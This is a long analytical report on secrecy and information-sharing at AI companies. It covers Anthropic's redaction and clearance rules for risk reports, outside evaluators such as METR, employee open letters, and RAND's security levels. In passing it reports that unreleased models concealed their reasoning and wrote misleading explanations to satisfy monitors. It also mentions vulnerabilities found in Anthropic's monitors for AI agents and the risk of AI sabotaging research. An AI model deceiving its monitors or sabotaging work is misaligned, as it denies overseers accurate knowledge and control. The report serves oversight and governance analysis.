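Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how employees deal with auditors. In his case, such a rule could have listed the people he could talk to, the subjects he could discuss and the channels he could use. If it had specified whether he could use Signal, he and OpenAI would have had little room to dispute whether his use of it was acceptable. Requiring a channel that saves messages would also have let both sides check what he had written.

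Balesni's case depends largely on what OpenAI had authorized. Permission to speak with Greenblatt about the proposal might not have included permission to send him the text. A written rule could have made that clear and required someone else to check the edited version for secrets. Such a rule would have protected OpenAI from an honest mistake and Balesni from a later accusation.

A rule about evaluators wouldn't have helped Wang, whose case was about an executive's inbox. It also couldn't have shown who talked to The Information or whether OpenAI had an undisclosed motive for the firings. A company could still look for a violation to justify removing a critic, but it would have to be a violation of a rule that other employees could read.

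Under Apollo Research's terms from November, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to the assessors. If any other employee contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These terms are clear to both sides and let the company keep track of what it reveals. But an employee who isn't on the list can't discuss a worry with Apollo unless OpenAI knows first.

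OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could read what employees tell each other. Korbak and Greenblatt had used that Slack to talk during the Hugging Face inquiry.

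## Anthropic's clearance levels and who reads its risk reports

Anthropic has published rules on which employees may read its assessments of how dangerous its models are, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Access depends on clearance, and "regular-clearance staff" are employees with the ordinary level of access to internal information.

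By October 2024, Anthropic was planning "multiple clearance levels", according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Each role would have its own permissions, including for training techniques, so that an attacker or a disloyal employee would get only some of the company's secrets.

### How the rule on risk reports changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to share summaries of its reports on models' abilities and safeguards with regular-clearance staff, leaving out any highly sensitive information. A subset of staff would get a minimally redacted version of the reports, to help reveal technical safety problems. Anthropic didn't say how large the subset would be.

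In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the rules much more open. It introduced risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These cover the evidence about what its models can do, the protections in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic promised to share the final, unredacted reports with its regular-clearance staff.

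Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, replaced that promise after less than five months. It requires the company to give the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. Regular-clearance staff outside that group get a minimally redacted version.

| Version | All regular-clearance staff | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Redacted summaries | Minimally redacted reports, for a subset of unstated size |
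| 3.0 (February 2026) | Unredacted reports | None |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Minimally redacted reports | Unredacted reports, for at least 200 employees |

Anthropic explained that some information might be both important to its risk assessment and sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. In effect, it accepts that most employees may now miss facts it considers relevant to the danger. They should still see considerably more than under the 2025 rule, which promised them only summaries.

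The policy doesn't include the company's headcount or how Anthropic chooses the 200 readers. That number is a minimum that doesn't rise as the company hires, so the readers could become a smaller share of the staff.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how Anthropic carries out the policy, propose changes to it for the board to approve. So Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presumably supported the July change.

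Anthropic also expects compartmentalization to become more important. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, companies use a mix of compartmentalization, controls and monitoring to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing models. It recommends similar limits on the models themselves, because an AI system that does much of a company's research could sabotage it.

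One of Anthropic's plans for that stage is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, which might reveal a pattern that no single team could see. The search would also cover "concerning behavior by insiders", so an employee looking into a danger outside her own project might worry about how that would appear in the logs.

### How readers could catch a bad redaction

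Anthropic says it may redact a report because of legal obligations, intellectual property (including technical details of models and training methods), public safety, privacy or other concerns. It promises to disclose each redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason, though often a very general one. It makes no such promise about the version for regular-clearance staff, so they might not know that something is missing.

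Employees who read the full report are meant to act as a check on the public version. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if it leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully assess whether its conclusions are right. The company says many employees will have the full text and can object if they think the public version is significantly redacted.

For example, suppose the public version says that a model's chain of thought is a reliable guide to its behavior, but a redacted passage describes a training method that might have taught the model to write misleading reasoning. An employee with the full report could tell that the public was missing something important, while one with only the public version would have no reason to object.

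An employee's objection to a redaction makes outside review mandatory only if two conditions are met. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy) must agree that the report is significantly redacted, and the report must cover a "highly capable" model. This means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automated research. Until then, outside review isn't mandatory even if the employee is right. Since April 2026, however, the Trust has been able to request one for any report.

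These readers matter more than they would have under the original policy. That policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put certain protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI. The current policy relies more on Anthropic's own arguments about risk, and a bad argument is harder to spot when some of the evidence has been removed.

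### What outside reviewers see

In a full outside review, reviewers get the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They can't reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can otherwise criticize the report freely. Neither the reviewing organization nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

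Since July, Anthropic has been able to give different sections of a risk report to different reviewers, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. This lets biologists review the section on biological weapons and computer scientists review the one on automated research. But it also means that no reviewer has to see the whole report. One might learn that a model is very good at finding security flaws, and another that Anthropic's monitoring misses some of what its models do. Each might find their own section only mildly worrying, even if the two findings would be more worrying together.

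### Reporting a violation

Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report the violation anonymously or by name. They can choose whether to send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive, and at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer must be available. If the report is about the officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation and to update the board every quarter.

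AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that this process covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and that Anthropic handles other misconduct separately. Anonymous reports go through a tool called NAVEX. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an update that expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

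This works well for an employee who knows that a colleague skipped a required test, but less well for one who thinks the model is too dangerous even though everyone followed the rules. In Version 2.2, Anthropic also promised ways for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall risk from its models. The governance section of Version 3.4 has no such promise, though Anthropic says it will ask for internal feedback on each risk report.

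None of these channels lets employees learn what their colleagues think. Feedback on a risk report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Trust. Noncompliance reports also go to the company's leaders. Ten employees could each report the same worry without finding out about the other nine. Unlike an allegation escrow, the system doesn't hold reports until others match them. Anthropic earlier promised to publish some information about internal noncompliance reports from time to time. Now it says only that it may announce confirmed violations that involve a material safety risk.

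Public outside reviews create more common knowledge. If a reviewer says that Anthropic has understated a risk, every employee can read the review and knows that everyone else can too. Employees still learn only what an outsider thinks, but the review gives them a reason to discuss the subject. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, so staff may hear from former colleagues.

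Sharing the reports also makes it a little easier for staff to compare concerns. A reader of the full version knows that at least 199 colleagues have the same facts. She can ask them what they think of a passage if she knows who they are, which the policy doesn't guarantee. Staff can also talk informally, for example on Slack.

### How many readers are enough

Each additional reader might notice a danger that the report's writers missed, but might also leak the report. The real rates are unknown, so suppose, using invented figures, that over a year each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking the report and a 1% chance of spotting and raising a missed danger. If readers act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* readers leaks it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that at least one raises the danger is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

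| Readers | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone raises the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |
| 1,500 | 78% | nearly 100% |

Increasing the number of readers from 50 to 200 more than doubles the chance of catching the danger and raises the chance of a leak by 13 percentage points. Increasing it from 200 to 1,500 raises the chance of catching the danger by only 13 points but the chance of a leak by 60.

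One more reader helps only if all *n* earlier readers missed the danger, so she raises the chance of catching it by 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ. She adds to the risk of a leak only if none of them leaked, so she raises that risk by 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ. The first increase starts out ten times as large as the second, but it shrinks faster as *n* grows. If a leak and a missed danger are equally bad, adding readers stops being worthwhile at about 254.

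Anthropic's minimum of 200 is close to that number, but only by coincidence, since the rates are invented. If missing the danger is ten times as bad as a leak, the break-even point rises to about 509 readers. If a leak is ten times as bad as missing the danger, the first reader adds as much expected harm as benefit.

All of this assumes there is a danger to find. If the reports miss a danger in only one year out of ten, missing it has to be ten times as bad as a leak to justify 254 readers. That is plausible if the danger is catastrophic and the leak reveals a product plan, but less plausible if the leak would help a careless competitor build the same dangerous model.

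Readers also aren't independent, so choosing the right ones can matter more than adding more of them. Suppose they belong to teams of ten whose members think so alike that if one misses the danger, they all do. Then 200 readers are only as good as 20 independent ones, and their chance of catching the danger falls from 87% to 18%. Anthropic would have the same 18% chance if it picked one person from each of the 20 teams, with a leak risk of only 2%.

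But a company whose employees are reluctant to object alone needs more readers, or a better way for them to find each other. Suppose a reader who spots the danger will raise it only if she finds another reader who has spotted it too, and that the two can always find each other. With 50 readers, the chance that at least one spots the danger is 39%, but the chance that at least two do is 9%. With 200 readers, the chance that at least two do is 60%. If a leak and a missed danger are equally bad, the break-even point rises from 254 readers to about 412.

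The strongest argument for Anthropic's current rule is that it allows different employees to read different versions of the text. Suppose 1,500 employees read a version without the most sensitive passages and 200 of them also read those passages. If nine out of ten missed dangers are visible in the version everyone reads, the chance of catching one is still about 99%. Limiting the sensitive passages to 200 readers reduces the chance that they leak from 78% to 18%. Even if half of the missed dangers are visible only in the sensitive passages, the chance of catching one is about 93%.

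These numbers look good for Anthropic, but they depend on the 200 readers being independent and willing to speak up. If the readers all came from a few teams, the company could miss most of the dangers that only those readers could see.

### METR's employees inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The six also have company hardware and office space. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

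Amodei had proposed in an essay the month before that AI companies bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic was giving selected outsiders more access a few months after it reduced what most of its own staff could read. The two decisions are compatible, since six people add very little to the risk of a leak.

Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This could help when need-to-know rules keep employees from comparing concerns with each other. An employee who is worried about a test can mention it to METR, and if METR hears the same concern from three teams, it can tell Anthropic or the public that the concern is widespread. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are stricter about such conversations.

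Employees may be less frank if their managers can find out what they told METR. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with staff. It is unclear whether Anthropic agreed to this.

METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. News reports differ on how far the architecture exclusion goes. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier and shorter report, says Anthropic can remove "certain model architecture details" from METR's publications, which would allow METR to study the architecture and take it into account. The later report says architecture is off limits altogether, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* also lists it among the things employees can't share.

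If architecture is off limits, METR can't directly check whether a model's design lets it do more of its thinking without writing it down, which is the danger that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned about. METR might notice that a new model solves harder problems with less written reasoning, but it would be hard to tell whether this came from a new design, from training, or from the model getting better at the task. METR also couldn't warn about a planned design before Anthropic had built a model with it. An employee worried about the design could tell METR that she was worried, but not why.

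People disagree about how much this matters. Buck and Anders think past architectures have mattered little for safety, and if the same is true of new ones, METR loses little. But an evaluator without access to new designs can't tell when that stops being true. A person familiar with companies' dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that limited access and information can make outside evaluations less rigorous and reduce confidence in them.

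Anthropic could narrow the gap without sharing its designs. For example, METR could ask whether a new architecture lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down than the previous one did, and someone who knew the design could answer yes or no. A yes would still give a competitor a valuable hint if it leaked, but it would reveal much less than the design.

The team's small size is a separate problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive and called the access exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both could be right, since six people who can look anywhere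 may find serious problems but can't establish that there are no others.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

### Evidence that Anthropic follows its rules

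The best evidence concerns outside review. METR (2025) reviewed a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. For that review, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions that, for an earlier review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR later published reviews of two sections of the August report, one on October 20 and the other on November 5.

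Anthropic has also let METR publish unflattering results. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of model tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk minimal. These lapses were fairly small, and it is reassuring that the company looked for them and published them, but they did not concern who could read its reports.

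None of this evidence shows how many employees have received an unredacted risk report, whether any of them has objected to a redaction, or what happened if they did. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it follows the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could ask for the list of people who received the unredacted report, and ask some of them whether they objected to a redaction and what happened if they did.

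## AI company staff who compared their concerns anyway

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In a group chat, an Anthropic employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and that it was "just public-facing now". Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called that a good thing. The people in this chat already knew what their colleagues thought, though none of Anthropic's official channels lets employees find that out.

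The messages appeared in a New York Times article, which The Irish Times republished. The article drew on accounts from a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, who said many researchers at the four companies discussed Coxon's posts in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, hoping to organize. Nine of them said that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already met in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that many agreed companies were building AI too quickly. Two said some workers joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private safety chats they belonged to.

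This is strong evidence that secrecy doesn't always stop worried employees from comparing concerns. Six of the employees said workers were also urging top executives to pause development. That week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its competitors.

Some also began to organize formally. Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. It is unclear how many have joined.

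Coxon was afraid of what competition would lead to. He didn't reveal a hidden test result, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his equity vested, so he had no shares to protect.

He did report that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Evan Hubinger, a more senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. An employee who wasn't in any group chat could now see that at least two insiders were seriously worried, and that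 everyone else at the company could see it too.

### A clearing house run by outsiders

Two years earlier, some employees had taken their worries to Gladstone AI, a consulting firm preparing a report for the US State Department on the national security risks of advanced AI. The firm spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told TIME in March 2024 that the project had become "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted their organizations were on course to avoid a catastrophe.

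One employee described a lax approach to safety. Another said their lab expected to build AGI soon but didn't have good enough ways to contain it. The report also said many technical staff privately thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a sophisticated thief.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that researchers lacked a good clearing house of their own. People who confided in Gladstone may also have confided in their colleagues, and Harris was describing the importance of his own work. He also said many of them kept quiet in public because they expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle, so access rules don't explain that silence.

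Gladstone quoted the employees without naming them or their companies. This protected them, but a worried engineer at OpenAI who read the quotations couldn't tell whether they came from colleagues or from people at another company, such as Meta.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Six of the 13 withheld their names, according to The Hill. The agreements they described would have restricted talking to a friend at another company much more than talking to a coworker.

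### More than a thousand signatures

The largest comparison of views so far was public. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that automated research might speed up AI progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

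The letter was open to employees of companies that build the most advanced AI. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that signers came from nearly a dozen firms and that the letter had circulated among employees before it became public. Signers didn't have to be researchers, and they included a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive as well as chief scientists.

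A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signers:

| Employer | Signers at launch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by August 2, when Simon Willison mentioned it on his blog. In September, Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* put it at nearly 1,400. Another count gives 394 for OpenAI, so its number evidently grew as well.

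Signers could hide their names but not their employers. At launch, 267 of them, or 24%, appeared only as "Anonymous" followed by a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes an OpenAI employee who gave the organizers his real name and appeared on the list under a pseudonym. It is unclear how the organizers checked where signers worked. Colleagues could easily have spotted a fake among the 867 named signers, but they had to trust the organizers about the anonymous ones.

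### What a public count adds

Suppose 30 tenants each think their building's elevator is unsafe. If they write to the landlord separately, only the landlord learns that there are 30 of them. If they sign a sheet in the lobby, the number becomes common knowledge, because everyone who walks past sees it and knows the neighbors do too.

Farrington Daniels polled the Chicago scientists in 1945 but reported the results to his superior and not to the scientists who voted. *Pacing the Frontier* let people see that others shared their concerns, and some signers wanted it for that reason. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, and in China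 and the US, see that the others also want to slow down.

If Schulman and Klingner were right, this common knowledge was still missing in July 2026, even though many employees were already talking to each other. A group chat creates common knowledge only among its members. Earlier that year, staff at Google and OpenAI had raised the same problem in a letter they signed about military uses of AI. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

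The July letter created common knowledge of a fairly mild opinion. As Mowshowitz pointed out, its signers asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, and didn't have to endorse any particular view of the risks. Jeremy Hadfield, who works at Anthropic, signed although he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell wrote that building machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Both signatures count equally in the total, so an employee who privately agrees with Edwards-Appell could learn from it that others are concerned, but not how many are as alarmed. The comments are more informative, but only 70 signers had left one by the end of launch day.

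Signing was also fairly safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies responded warmly. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing AI development. A smaller share of signers were anonymous than in 2024, perhaps only because the 2026 letter was less likely to annoy an employer. We can infer little from this about how many people would sign something their chief executive opposed.

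A count of signers can even discourage people. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees in mid-2025, so if it hasn't shrunk since, 394 signers are at most about 13% of its staff. The rest may have disagreed, been too busy, never seen the petition or been afraid to sign. A worried employee who assumes that they all disagreed would feel more alone than before, though more of her colleagues probably share her concerns than she thinks.

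Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the letter in July, as had Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who spoke out in the days after Coxon's resignation. All four signed a mild statement alongside a thousand others, then said something much stronger six weeks later. This is consistent with people waiting to speak until they have seen enough others do so. But people worried enough to speak out in September would probably have signed in July anyway, so the sequence doesn't show that the letter encouraged them.

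### The November account of unreleased models

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they said some models had concealed how they reached their answers or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control.

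Some of the employees thought that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when it was costly. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

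Some of this is more than opinion, because an unreleased model's behavior in testing is a safety finding, and companies often restrict such findings. If employees were debating these results, access rules kept less evidence from them than one might fear.

But the two dozen sources hadn't necessarily all seen the same results. Some weren't employees, since Axios spoke to people inside and outside the companies, according to Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the article. One source might have known about a misleading explanation and another about a failed attempt to contain a model, and perhaps only the reporters put the two together. In that case the sources would have learned the whole story when it was published. Pooling findings this way is very bad for security, because it also reveals them to competitors and spies.

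The article came out nearly eight weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who said they lost their jobs because of their outside contacts. Some people evidently still talked to reporters, though the dismissals may have deterred some at OpenAI.

### Gossip between companies

People at different companies also trade information informally. Buck, the Redwood Research staff member whose 2026 post argued that secret model designs have rarely mattered for safety, has many friends at AI companies but doesn't work at one. He often gets "great gossip" about one company from friends at another, according to Buck and Anders.

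He used this experience to estimate how much more insiders know. For the purpose of making AI go well, he thought seeing everything that an employee of a leading AI company sees would be as useful to him as knowing now what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months or so. The company staff he asked gave similar answers, but he wasn't very sure of the number and said he would like someone to do a proper survey.

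Buck also thought that companies have "some compartmentalization", but that a technical employee still knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and someone like him doesn't. Even if he is right, technical staff could still lack something important, as the workers at Oak Ridge did when they knew a lot about handling uranium but lacked one fact about slow neutrons.

Gossip can weaken security. The researchers Buck knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers have occasionally told him what seemed to be important proprietary secrets. Such leaks give companies a reasonable case for stricter rules. Gossip is also unreliable. Buck heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about its chain-of-thought training, which it was keeping secret.

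Buck knew of relatively little information that was widely known across the leading companies but not public. So when people from OpenAI and Anthropic meet for dinner, they can easily compare how worried they are and how their managers react to bad news, which he considered hard for outsiders to assess but not really secret. They are much less likely to be able to compare test results. Buck expected gossip to stop if AI began to speed up its own development, when outsiders would need the information most.

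### Sharing a worry without sharing the evidence

Staff can share opinions through these channels more easily than restricted findings, so the channels can fix comparison loss while leaving much of the evidence loss in place. In the earlier example, four teams had separate test results that each raised the chance of danger from 5% to 14%. If one member of each team joins a group chat and writes "I'm a bit worried", they learn that they share a concern, which could give them the courage to raise it with a manager. But they could easily go on thinking that the chance of danger is about 14%, when the combined results would put it at 81%, because nobody has said that each worry comes from a different test.

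They could also make the opposite mistake. Much of the worry in the summer of 2026 followed the Hugging Face attack, which everyone in the industry had heard about, so a hundred anxious messages about it would still be mostly one piece of evidence. To tell these situations apart, the people in the chat would have to say whether their worry came from the news or from something they had seen at work. They could often do this without describing what they saw.

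Some signers of the July letter did roughly this in public. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models do more of the work every month, including designing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up the company's progress. He showed readers that his concern came from direct experience without revealing any training method.

### The people reporters don't meet

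Reporters mostly hear from staff who discuss their concerns with colleagues. At a hypothetical company with 3,000 employees, 100 might belong to safety chats while 500 worry alone. A reporter who meets one member of a chat can get introductions to the others, but nobody can introduce the reporter to the 500, because nobody knows they are worried. An article based on interviews with a dozen chat members would read the same whether 500 other employees worried alone or none did.

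Several of the people who spoke out in September also work on safety, where discussing the dangers of AI is part of the job. An engineer on a restricted product may have no colleagues who do that work. She could sign a public letter about the pace of AI, but she can't raise a concern about the product in a company-wide channel without revealing what she works on.

Connor Leahy ran Conjecture when it adopted its secrecy policy and is now US director of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. He told the Times that people had long been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". He was talking about speaking in public, and people who stay silent in public can still complain to coworkers.

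Neither the letter nor the news reports measured whether employees misjudge how worried their colleagues are. Mowshowitz, a close observer who doesn't work at an AI company, called the number of signatures strong evidence that support was "stronger than we thought", which suggests that he had underestimated it. A survey could test this among employees by asking how worried they are and what share of their colleagues they think are worried. If 60% said they were worried but the average guess was 30%, many would be underestimating their colleagues' worry. To find out whether need-to-know rules were responsible, the surveyors could ask people on restricted projects and people doing similar work in the open to guess about the whole company, then compare the two groups' answers.

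## Proposals to make AI development more secret

In 2026, staff at AI companies could compare their worries partly because their employers still shared information fairly openly within the company. Some security experts want much stricter rules because they think a foreign state could steal the most capable AI systems. Their critics mostly agree that companies should guard model weights, but argue that developing powerful AI in secret would leave too few people able to notice a danger.

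### Five levels of protection for weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. It had interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Each level adds to the measures below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Insiders and access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees can reach the weights |
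| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | The whole development team may have access; the level doesn't cover insider threats |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people have access, and some uses need more than one person's approval |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | The company occasionally tests employees' integrity |
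| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Everyone works under supervision |

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company couldn't secure its weights without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. To ease the conflict, RAND suggested letting people use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, so that researchers could still experiment on a model.

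Weights are also easier to contain because they are so large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the company's hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the servers. Copying the model would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A 20-kilobyte description of its design would get out in a fiftieth of a second, or an engineer could memorize it. Some of RAND's experts called such bandwidth limits incredibly useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use them.

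RAND judged in 2024 that Level 5 security was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Work on it since then has mostly produced plans. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and buildings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in 2026, sets requirements for AI data centers. Thiergart said in the talk *Security* that AI developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, which even Level 2 forbids.

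### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding ideas

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed earlier that year, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting model weights wasn't enough. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years. If China stole the weights of such a system, it could automate its own research too, and the American lead would vanish. Those weights didn't exist yet, but companies were already developing the methods for building them. He thought stealing these methods, which he called algorithmic secrets, would help China as much as making its computing cluster at least ten times larger.

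That figure is plausible. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold saving represents a little over two years of progress. A thief would gain that much only if they were two years behind, had enough computers to use the methods, and could not discover them independently.

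Aschenbrenner thought people were too defeatist about keeping ideas secret. Many employees need to know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but perhaps only dozens need the details that make it work. A company could vet those people, separate them from other projects and monitor them closely. He wanted researchers to eventually have security clearances and work in rooms built for classified material. He expected the US government to take charge and move a few hundred researchers to a secure location.

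His argument is partly about safety. A country with a two-year lead could stop for several months to fix a dangerous model, while one with a two-month lead might feel it couldn't. The argument assumes that the leading country would use the time to fix the model.

### What locking up a design would involve

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND, worked out what protecting algorithmic secrets would require. They defined five more levels, matched to the same five kinds of attacker, and called compartmentalization the "central organizing principle". They took no position on which secrets should get which level.

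In their main example, Dr. Chen chooses training data at an invented company. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data:

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the whole recipe in the other team's files |
| 2 | Her manager asks the team's leader, who shares a summary |
| 3 | A cleared colleague writes a summary that leaves out the methods, and software flags the transfer |
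| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and a hidden mark identifies her copy |
| 5 | She doesn't know who is on the other team, so go-betweens who can't see the technical content pass on her request |

Suppose Dr. Chen has noticed that the model writes down less of its reasoning than before, and suspects that the recipe rewards this. She could send a question, and even at Level 5 she might get a useful answer, but only if she knows what to ask. Someone on the other team might know about the reward but not about the change in the model's behavior, and so have no reason to ask anything. Even if both were worried, they couldn't find each other.

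The same barriers that limit what a spy can learn also make it more likely that staff will miss evidence of danger. Suppose a company divides 60 researchers into six compartments of ten. A spy who recruits one of them gets only about a sixth of the secrets. But if a danger becomes clear only when two facts are combined, and two researchers picked at random hold one each, the chance that they share a compartment is 9 in 59, or about 15%. People who work together tend to learn related facts, so the chance would be higher at a company that chose its boundaries well.

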